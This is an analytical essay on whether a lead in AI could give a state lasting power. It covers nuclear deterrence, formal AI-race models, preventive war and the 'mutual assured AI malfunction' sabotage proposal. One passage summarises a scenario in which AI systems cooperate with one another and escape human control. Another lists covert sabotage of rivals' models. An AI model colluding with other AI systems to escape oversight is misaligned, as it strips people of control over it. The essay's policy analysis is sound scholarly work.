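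North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares a conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more.

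AI would remove this protection only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed nearly every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. For the first strike, it would have to find all the submarines and mobile launchers at about the same time. If a defender has four submarines and 100 launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 104 is only about 35 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine may carry dozens of warheads.

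AI could combine the reports of many sensors far better than people do. Edward Geist of RAND, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Fearon cites, doubts that any computer could do this well enough, because the defender can keep adding decoys. The attacker also could not rehearse, so if its AI estimated a 99.9 per cent chance of success, that figure would come from simulations that nobody had checked against a real attack.

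An attacker might instead disrupt the command system so that surviving forces never receive the order to fire. The attacker would then not have to succeed against each launcher separately, since one flaw could affect them all. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more rigorously than they do now. The disruption would probably be temporary too, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of the people in the command system, but thinks such an AI would create even larger problems.

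Large numbers pose the same problem for missile defence. Against 300 warheads, a system that stopped 99 per cent would let three through on average and have only about a 5 per cent chance of stopping them all. A state trying to preserve its nuclear deterrent can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or use something other than missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of its concern about American missile defences.

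Some specialists are less confident. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy and sensors were already making nuclear forces more vulnerable. Small or badly protected arsenals could be in danger long before large ones. Fearon's argument also assumes that the threatened state has time to respond. A state can deploy decoys or disperse its launchers fairly quickly, but a new class of submarine takes many years to build. If AI produced decades of military progress within two or three years, as Aschenbrenner expects, the slower responses would come too late.

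Even so, the attacker has the harder task, because it must be nearly certain of success against every part of the arsenal, while the defender only has to keep that success in doubt. On present evidence, a planning AI is much more likely to weaken confidence in some nuclear forces than to make a large, well-protected arsenal useless.

### The danger of believing otherwise

A state's loss of confidence in its deterrent could be dangerous by itself. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state may strike first if it believes a rival could soon neutralise its deterrent. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which would leave governments little time to agree on standards and how to check that they are met.

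Karl Mueller of RAND expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and thinks armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. He still agrees that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more for stability than what it can do. Fearon also partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but that fear of one could make an intense crisis more dangerous and start a new arms race.

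A later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), warns that a race based on belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage would put the United States itself at serious risk. It proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, an idea borrowed from the Cold War, when a superpower whose forces could survive a surprise attack had less reason to fear one.

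### Winning a war, coercing a rival and keeping the gains

How large an advantage a state needs depends on its aims. It would need a decisive advantage to conquer a nuclear-armed state or seize territory that such a state considers vital, but a moderate one may be enough against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a region it disputed with Armenia. He allows that AI could also help a state take marginal territory from a nuclear power. Once both sides have the technology, he expects it to favour the defender, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross open ground.

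Coercion without war also requires a decisive advantage if the demand threatens the opponent's survival. A moderate advantage could help with a smaller demand, such as one over a fishing boundary or a tariff. A planning AI could help a government choose demands the opponent would accept, but it would not make the opponent care less about what was at stake.

A state can keep economic and institutional gains without being able to defeat anyone, if those gains take a form that outlasts its lead. In 1945, the United States had about a third of the votes in the new International Monetary Fund. It now has about 16.5 per cent, but it can still block the most important decisions because the members raised the threshold for them from 80 to 85 per cent as its share fell. Britain and France likewise still have the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council that they obtained in 1945, although both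 have since lost their empires.

The United States owed its influence over these institutions largely to its wealth and its part in winning the war. Governments negotiated the rules of the International Monetary Fund in 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a clearer case of a technological lead becoming a legal privilege. It recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Other states accepted this unequal rule partly because it also limited their neighbours. The five could not enforce it everywhere, and several countries that stayed outside the treaty or left it have built nuclear weapons.

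Faster growth alone may not produce a lasting gain. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, both growing at 3 per cent a year, and AI raises one country's growth to 10 per cent. If its rival gets the same AI two years later, the leader's economy will be about 14 per cent larger at that point. If the rival gets it after four months, the difference will be only about 2 per cent. If both then grow at 10 per cent, the percentage gap will remain, but it may close if the rival can buy better systems and avoid the leader's mistakes. The leader has a better chance of staying ahead if it has used the time to set technical standards or win customers who would find it expensive to switch.

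Within a country, a small advantage from a better planning AI might be enough for a party to win a close election. The party could then appoint judges for life or redraw electoral districts, which would preserve some of its power even after its opponents bought the same system. A moderate, temporary lead may therefore matter more in domestic politics than between nuclear powers, because no election gives one nuclear power authority over another.

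### Different paths to AGI and different world orders

Whether a state can turn a temporary lead in AI into lasting power depends partly on how many others can build the same AI. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight possible futures that differ in who benefits from AGI and in whether one actor or several lead its development.

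| Outcome | Several developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 specialists and chose future scenarios for their possible impact rather than their likelihood. The scenarios help show what each outcome requires, but they cannot show how probable it is.

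In The New '90s, a scenario by Pavel and colleagues, AI is better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of it. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it, and the United States can set the terms of access. This scenario comes closest to what those who want to reach AGI first hope for, but it requires a longer lead than most estimates for 2026 support. Pavel and colleagues also assume that adversaries become too weak to challenge American leadership, without explaining how this would happen to states with nuclear weapons. In the real 1990s, the United States had no equal, but Russia kept its nuclear arsenal and North Korea continued to work on one.

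In the coalition scenario, which requires less dominance, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, and defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones. The United States and its allies gain an advantage because they adopt the technology quickly and together restrict access to chips. They would lose this advantage if the allies fell out, since the United States does not control the whole chip supply chain. Pavel and colleagues also doubt that leading in development is always necessary, because a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

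In Cold War 2, the United States and China build roughly equal AI systems, and China counts as the winner because the United States loses its earlier superiority. Neither can defeat the other, so they compete to make other countries dependent on their AI. A country that had built its ministries and armed forces around one supplier's system would find it hard to change sides, so each superpower has a reason to win customers early.

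The Authoritarian Advantage scenario assumes that AGI suits dictatorships better than democracies. Dictators often receive bad advice because their subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth, and an honest planning AI could correct this. It would be less useful if officials trained it to please the dictator, or if he replaced it whenever he disliked its answers. In this scenario, China gains its lead by using AI widely in business and society. Experts consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) thought China was unlikely to make the next major breakthrough but might be better at integrating existing technology.

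In two of the centralised futures, nobody ends up in control of a lasting advantage. In The AGI Coup, a few companies build systems that cooperate with one another and escape human control. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears falling permanently behind and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, before the American lead grows.

In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap to build or easy to steal, so companies, criminals and political groups have it as well as states. The United States and China both become weaker because they must deal with many capable opponents at once. The Corked Bottle begins with a serious accident, after which governments agree to limit AGI and inspect data centres. The two superpowers sign but secretly keep developing AGI at a slower pace, so each still has to guess how far ahead the other is.

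## When the size of the prize makes states race

Even if a lead in AI is hard to turn into lasting power, states may race for it if they expect to gain enough. Several researchers have built formal models to work out how large the expected gain must be. In these models, that threshold depends mostly on how dangerous hurrying is, how much it improves a state's chances of winning, and what the loser still gets.

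### Trading safety for speed

Most of this work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

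score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never switch on an AI.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high even without hatred if the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

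Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by going below 0.2. Its AI would then work at most 20 per cent of the time, so winning would be worth no more than 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. If the leader took more precautions than this, the follower would undercut it. The general rule is:

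leader's safety = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

If e were 1 instead, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent.

### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. Teams may know nobody's capability (not even their own, if they cannot tell how hard the AI is to build), only their own, or everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. For n teams and a small μ, the chance of disaster is:

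- nobody's capability known: 1 − μ/(en)
- only their own known: 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))
- everyone's known: 1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

When μ is larger, some teams take full precautions and the formulas change. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams at the highest level of enmity, calculated from the full set of formulas.

| μ | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
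|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take the fewest risks, because each has an even chance of winning and a small cut in safety will rarely change the result. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety. If teams know only their own capability, a team that cuts safety wins only when both are weak, since the stronger team always wins. If they also know each other's capability, two strong teams that are nearly equal will cut safety too, and when μ is large this happens more often than both teams being weak.

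Openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. When enmity (e) is 0.5 and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent if teams know everyone's capability and 56 per cent if they know only their own. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, enmity at its highest and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is at least 60 per cent in all three situations.

Knowing that a rival is far behind can also remove the reason to race. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would not succeed in building an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which quotes him, adds luck to the model. It uses Hirshleifer's difference formula for the odds, in which a parameter m, called decisiveness, determines how much a small lead matters. A state whose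 score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20. In the original model the state with the higher score always wins, as if m were infinite.

In the main example, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. When luck matters a lot, close rivals gain little by cutting safety, and openness still lets a state that is far behind stop taking desperate risks. But when luck hardly matters, close rivals cut safety drastically.

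Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to rise as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. If AI develops in the same way, the published test results that Kreps wants governments to rely on would calm rivals early in a race but could make its final stage more dangerous.

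The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use fit their model only loosely. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race under secrecy, in which a state that believes it is weak takes risks. But Khrushchev was bluffing, and the model covers only states that lack information, not states that receive false information. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 better illustrates openness between close rivals, because it prompted Washington to speed up a delayed satellite project. The first American satellite followed four months later.

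### When hurrying pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, simplify the choice. In their model, published by RAND, two countries choose at the same time between a cautious pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first. The model has four quantities:

- A is what the winner gets.
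- B is what the loser gets.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them hurries, for example from misuse or loss of control.
- x is the chance that a cautious country beats one that hurries, which is less than one half.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. Suppose country 1's rival is cautious. Country 1 can then expect 0.5A + 0.5B if it is cautious too, and (1 − x)A + xB − c if it hurries. Subtracting one from the other shows that hurrying is better if:

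(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The first bracket is how much hurrying raises country 1's chance of winning, and the second is how much more the winner gets than the loser.

If the rival hurries, country 1 loses c whether or not it hurries too, so c doesn't affect its choice. Hurrying improves its result by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever winning is worth more than losing. A country in this model therefore never wants to be the only cautious one.

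Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Hurrying is then worth 0.2 × 80, or 16, before the shared cost. The table shows one country's result for these numbers with two costs, and for a case where the loser gets 60.

| | B = 20, c = 10 | B = 20, c = 25 | B = 60, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| It hurries alone | 66 | 51 | 78 |
| Both hurry | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| It is cautious alone | 34 | 19 | 62 |

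When B is 20 and c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both hurry and get 50 each, although they would each get 60 if both were cautious. When c is 25, a country that hurries while the other is cautious gets 51, less than the 60 it would get if both were cautious, so they are in a coordination game.

Abraham and colleagues assume that c is the same whether one country hurries or both do, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. Suppose c is 10 if one country hurries and 30 if both do. With B at 20, a country whose rival hurries would get 34 by being cautious and 30 by hurrying too. Each country would then want to hurry only if the other did not, and a country that hurried early might persuade its rival to be cautious.

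### What the loser still receives

In the last column of the table, only the loser's payoff, B, changes. Raising B from 20 to 60 cuts the gain from hurrying from 16 to 8, so a loss of 10 from hurrying is enough to make caution stable. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma ends once B is above 50.

B measures what a country still receives if its rival gets AGI first, such as medicines, trade or access to the system itself. The incentive to race therefore depends on how exclusive AGI's benefits are, not on their total value. If AGI were worth 1,000 to the winner and 920 to the loser, the gain from hurrying would still be 16. If it were worth 1,000 to both, neither country would have a reason to hurry.

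Governments can influence what their rivals expect B to be. The White House's promise of a lasting AI advantage gives China reason to expect little if it loses. A government could instead promise the loser a share. If the winner in the example handed over 20 of its 100, the loser would have 40, the gap would shrink from 80 to 40, and the gain from hurrying would fall to 8. Two cautious countries would still expect 60 each, so neither would give up anything on average by agreeing to this in advance.

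In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise of this kind to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. Companies agree beforehand that the winner will donate a share of its profits to good causes. The donation narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity, so the winner takes more precautions. Bova and colleagues find that joining the agreement is often in every company's interest, especially when the competition is most dangerous.

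The winner might break any such promise. Bova and colleagues concede that a company with enormous profits might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would be even harder to hold to its word, and the promise matters most when the advantage is largest. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits of superintelligence after the race would reduce the incentive to race only if China believed it beforehand. *The IAEA Solution* considers an exchange that could take place before anyone wins, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard does not pursue one kind of technology.

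Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about exclusivity by modelling three companies that race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, they get there in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. If every company published its research findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead.

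In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and about 4 per cent under the common rule. Removing the competition for commercial leadership closes over 90 per cent of this gap, or 69 per cent if the chance of catastrophe in the race is only 25 per cent. These figures are illustrative, because Gan took the speed of the race from a scenario by AI forecasters and then set the strength of the competition to make the model reproduce that speed. Gan notes that publication would also help foreign rivals catch up.

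### Racing over many rounds

Real governments can change their pace as they learn more, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. In each round, there is a probability p that neither country builds it, in which case both earn an interim return from the AI they already have.

Suppose first that each country must keep to one pace until AGI arrives. Let C be a country's interim return when both are cautious, and F its return when it hurries alone. Caution is stable if:

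C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the last bracket is 16 − 10, or 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country must earn at least 0.67 more per round by being cautious than by hurrying alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 6 more. A cautious country might earn more if accidents elsewhere drove customers towards its products. But a country that hurries may well have better products sooner, which would make the interim returns another reason to race.

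Caution is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Suppose that both are cautious until one hurries, that both then hurry for good, and that interim returns are the same at either pace. The country that hurries first gains 16 only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival reacts. But it loses 10 for certain, because from then on somebody will build AGI in a hurry. Hurrying first is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − p) × 16 is more than 10, where 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives within the round. That chance must be more than 62.5 per cent.

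A round is in effect the time a rival needs to notice cheating and speed up. If inspectors could detect cheating within a month, the agreement would hold even when AGI was probably only a year or two away, but if a country could hide a project for three years, its rival might find out too late. Aschenbrenner and the supporters of inspections disagree about which case is more realistic. Repetition also stops helping if both countries know which round will be the last. Both would hurry in that round regardless, so neither could be punished for hurrying in the one before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they would not cooperate at all.

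### When a pause serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, uses a similar model to argue that a state may want to pause work on superintelligence for selfish reasons. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the superintelligence is uncontrolled, every state loses L, which can be greater than the value of winning.

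Each state either races or pauses. A racing state has a safety level, s, of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state is completely safe but moves more slowly. The last variable, σ, represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A state that races against an equally capable rival that pauses has an 82 per cent chance of winning when σ is 0.1 and a 68 per cent chance when σ is 0.2.

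If the rival pauses, it is in a state's interest to pause as well when:

L ≥ W × r × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) / (1 − s) − 1

Here r is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If the rival races, L must be higher before pausing becomes the better choice:

L ≥ s × W × r × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

The table gives both thresholds for two equally capable states. Between the two thresholds, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

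| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if L is below | Both pause if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When the loser gets nothing, a government that considers foreign domination as bad as a catastrophe has an L of 0, so it will race. At the threshold L of 1.6, the loss from defeat to catastrophe is larger than the gain from defeat to victory. Giving the loser 0.3 instead of nothing halves this threshold, so here too a less exclusive prize makes restraint easier. Greater uncertainty also makes restraint easier, because neither state can be confident that racing would bring victory.

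The result changes when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause. If L is 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the follower races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If L is 4, both pause. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more optimistic about the follower. They find that if the two are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

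Pausing is unusually attractive in this model because the leading state can pause and still go on to build a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. If a 5 per cent risk remained after pausing, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.0. A permanent ban would be different because nobody would get the benefits of superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. It shows that many people worry about AI, but not that a government would rank loss of control above defeat by a rival. The Pentagon's AI strategy suggests the opposite, since it treats moving too slowly as the greater risk.

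*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when each side moves, because a state that waits still suffers if its rival's AI fails. The two papers disagree mainly about whether one state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. It does if the rival would also hold back, or would otherwise have lost to a reckless winner. Restraint does not reduce the risk if the rival will build an unsafe system first anyway.

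### Two states, one finish line and shared beliefs

The RAND and moratorium models treat the race as a contest between two governments that each make a single decision. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Few of them could afford to compete at the frontier, but several of those that could are American companies, which race against one another as well as against China. In Gan's model, one company slowing down achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow down only partly.

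A government could impose such a rule at home, but it would have to consider how foreign companies would respond. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, avoids the question. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play governments and AI companies, provides some evidence about these assumptions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what its facilitators learned from 43 games. Companies usually sided with their own government, which supports the use of two players. But companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, and American elections disrupted long-term strategy. A real government that chooses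 caution may therefore find that its companies are still hurrying, or that its successor abandons the policy.

The players also often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. When one bloc did pull ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. These models of a race leave out that option. The games are weak evidence of how real leaders would behave, because the designers wrote the rules and the findings come from the facilitators' recollections.

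If the race continues after one state builds the system, the prize for being first may be much smaller. When a rival builds the same system four months later, the leader has had exclusive use for only four months. Unless the leader can do something irreversible in that time, B is close to A and there is little reason to hurry. Supporters of primacy expect that such a period could be decisive, so in the RAND model's terms they are claiming that B is very low.

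If the state that loses the race also finishes its system, either state's system could cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this case by letting the loser's tests add to the risk. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. When enmity is at its highest and neither state knows its own capability, making the loser responsible for half the overall risk can halve the safety level both choose.

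Finally, the RAND model assumes that both countries agree on the size of the prize and the danger. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, as before, but the United States estimates the shared cost at 25 and China estimates it at 10. China will hurry whatever the United States does. The United States would prefer that both be cautious, but once it expects China to hurry, it does better by hurrying too, because its payoff is then 35 instead of 19. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that when states differ in how much they mind a disaster, the more careful state takes fewer precautions than it would against an equally careful rival.

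The United States would make the same choice if China also estimated the cost at 25 but American officials believed its estimate was 10. Both countries would then want a coordinated pause, but the American mistake about China's estimate would still start the race.

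## Whether rivals would attack, sabotage or negotiate

Besides speeding up its own work, a state that expects its rival to win the AI race can attack before the rival grows stronger, sabotage the rival's AI projects or try to reach an agreement. In the simplest agreement, the leading state would promise not to use its future strength against the other, but it could break that promise once it was strong.

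Political scientists call this the commitment problem. James Fearon described it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) as one reason states fight even when a deal would leave both sides better off. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war even if each side fully knows the other's strength and aims.

### A worked example

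Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that earns its holder 1 a year. Each state values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's, so holding the territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A war would permanently settle who owns it and cost each side 1.

If B gains 10 by winning a war and loses 1 by fighting, an even chance of winning today makes war now worth 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4. But A is about to finish a planning AI that will cut B's chance to 10 per cent next year. War would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1, or 0, to B, so A could keep all the income from then on without B fighting. The most A can offer B now is all of this year's income, which is 1, so B does better by attacking.

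This leaves both states worse off. If they shared the income equally forever, each would get 5. A would willingly promise that today, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

If war costs each side 5, war now is worth 0 to B, so B gives way and accepts any share of this year's income. With these numbers, B attacks only if war costs less than 4. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war enormously, so a nuclear-armed state may tolerate a shift in power that would otherwise have led it to attack. A larger prize has the opposite effect. If the territory earned 3 a year, war would be worth 10 to B even at a cost of 5, while peace would be worth at most 3. A government that thinks its country's survival is at stake may therefore accept a very costly war.

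A slower shift could also prevent war. If B's chance of winning fell by 5 percentage points a year, it would take eight years to fall from 50 to 10 per cent. B would never attack, even with a war cost of 1, because A could always offer it enough of the current year's income to make waiting worthwhile. In the first year, for example, peace could be worth up to 4.15 to B, compared with 4 for war. Much of the disagreement about whether AI will cause a war is about whether power would shift suddenly or gradually.

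### How likely an attack is

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive one is meant to stop an imminent attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. They treat AGI as a political problem and leave aside whether it is technically possible. They conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

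The second finding may seem surprising, since warnings about preventive war usually concern the state that is behind. The example above shows one way it could happen. Suppose A already has the AI and a 90 per cent chance of winning, which will drop to 50 per cent when B builds the same system next year. The table compares A's choice with B's earlier one, where the chance of winning also falls by 40 percentage points.

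| State | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most it can get from peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, falling from 50% to 10% | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B, falling from 50% to 10% | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A, falling from 90% to 50% | 1 | 8 | 4.6 |
| A, falling from 90% to 50% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

At a cost of 5, A attacks but B gives way, because A is much more likely to win. A also knows that its AI works, while B would have to act on a guess about an unfinished project. But A could hardly have a 90 per cent chance of winning anything worth having against a rival with survivable nuclear weapons, which supports the low overall estimate.

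Other writers think an attack is much more likely. Patell and Guest place Burdette at the low end of the range of opinion and Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, at the high end. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites as a precedent that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not do so, and it had also rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union.

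Some states have carried out such attacks. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. These are only a few cases, but they fit the example, in which how much a war would harm a state decides whether it attacks.

### Sabotage as a substitute for war

A state that would lose too much by going to war might still slow its rival down. Suppose B can keep the odds even by sabotaging A's AI projects, at a cost of 0.2 a year, and the two states then share the income equally. B gets 0.3 a year, which is worth 3 in total. B would still rather fight if war costs 1, but if war costs 5, sabotage is better for B than either fighting or giving way.

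This assumes that sabotage never leads to war. If sabotage had a 10 per cent chance of leading to war each year, it would be worth only about 1.6 to B. If the annual chance were above about 22 per cent, B would do better to give way.

Two states can also end up sabotaging each other when neither is about to lose. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but the equilibrium of the one-round game is mutual sabotage.

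Slowing a rival's AI does not raise a state's own growth, so one reason to do it is concern about relative power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two economies would each grow by 4 per cent a year, and that sabotage lowers the victim's growth by 2 percentage points and the saboteur's by half a point. A government will sabotage its rival if it would give up more than a quarter of a point of its own growth to lower the rival's by one point. If both governments would accept that trade, they sabotage each other and each economy grows by 1.5 per cent.

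Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which a breakthrough in AGI might make possible), repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. In the race model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repetition made caution easier to sustain. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version, which includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its makers intend. Even there, the two countries have reason to cooperate only on keeping the technology from spreading.

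### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They introduce the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to disable any rival's attempt to dominate them by building superintelligence. The rival would endanger every other state if it lost control of the system, and could impose its will on them if it kept control. A state that expects sabotage either way will not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, without any treaty.

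They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. spying on a rival's AI developers, for example through flaws in their phones or messaging software;
2. covert sabotage, such as paying or blackmailing an employee to tamper with a model, or quietly degrading its training so that the result is disappointing;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
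5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, and think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. It would exist alongside nuclear deterrence, but states would be threatening to stop an AI project before anyone had used the AI, rather than to punish an attack that had already happened.

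Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff would delay superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that opened its data centres to inspectors would be less likely to be attacked. They do not want the standoff to last for decades. While it lasted, states would go on competing in chips, drones and ordinary uses of AI, and would keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

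### Where to draw the line

MAIM therefore needs a line between acceptable competition and a bid for dominance. In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that there is no obvious threshold for an attack. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war.

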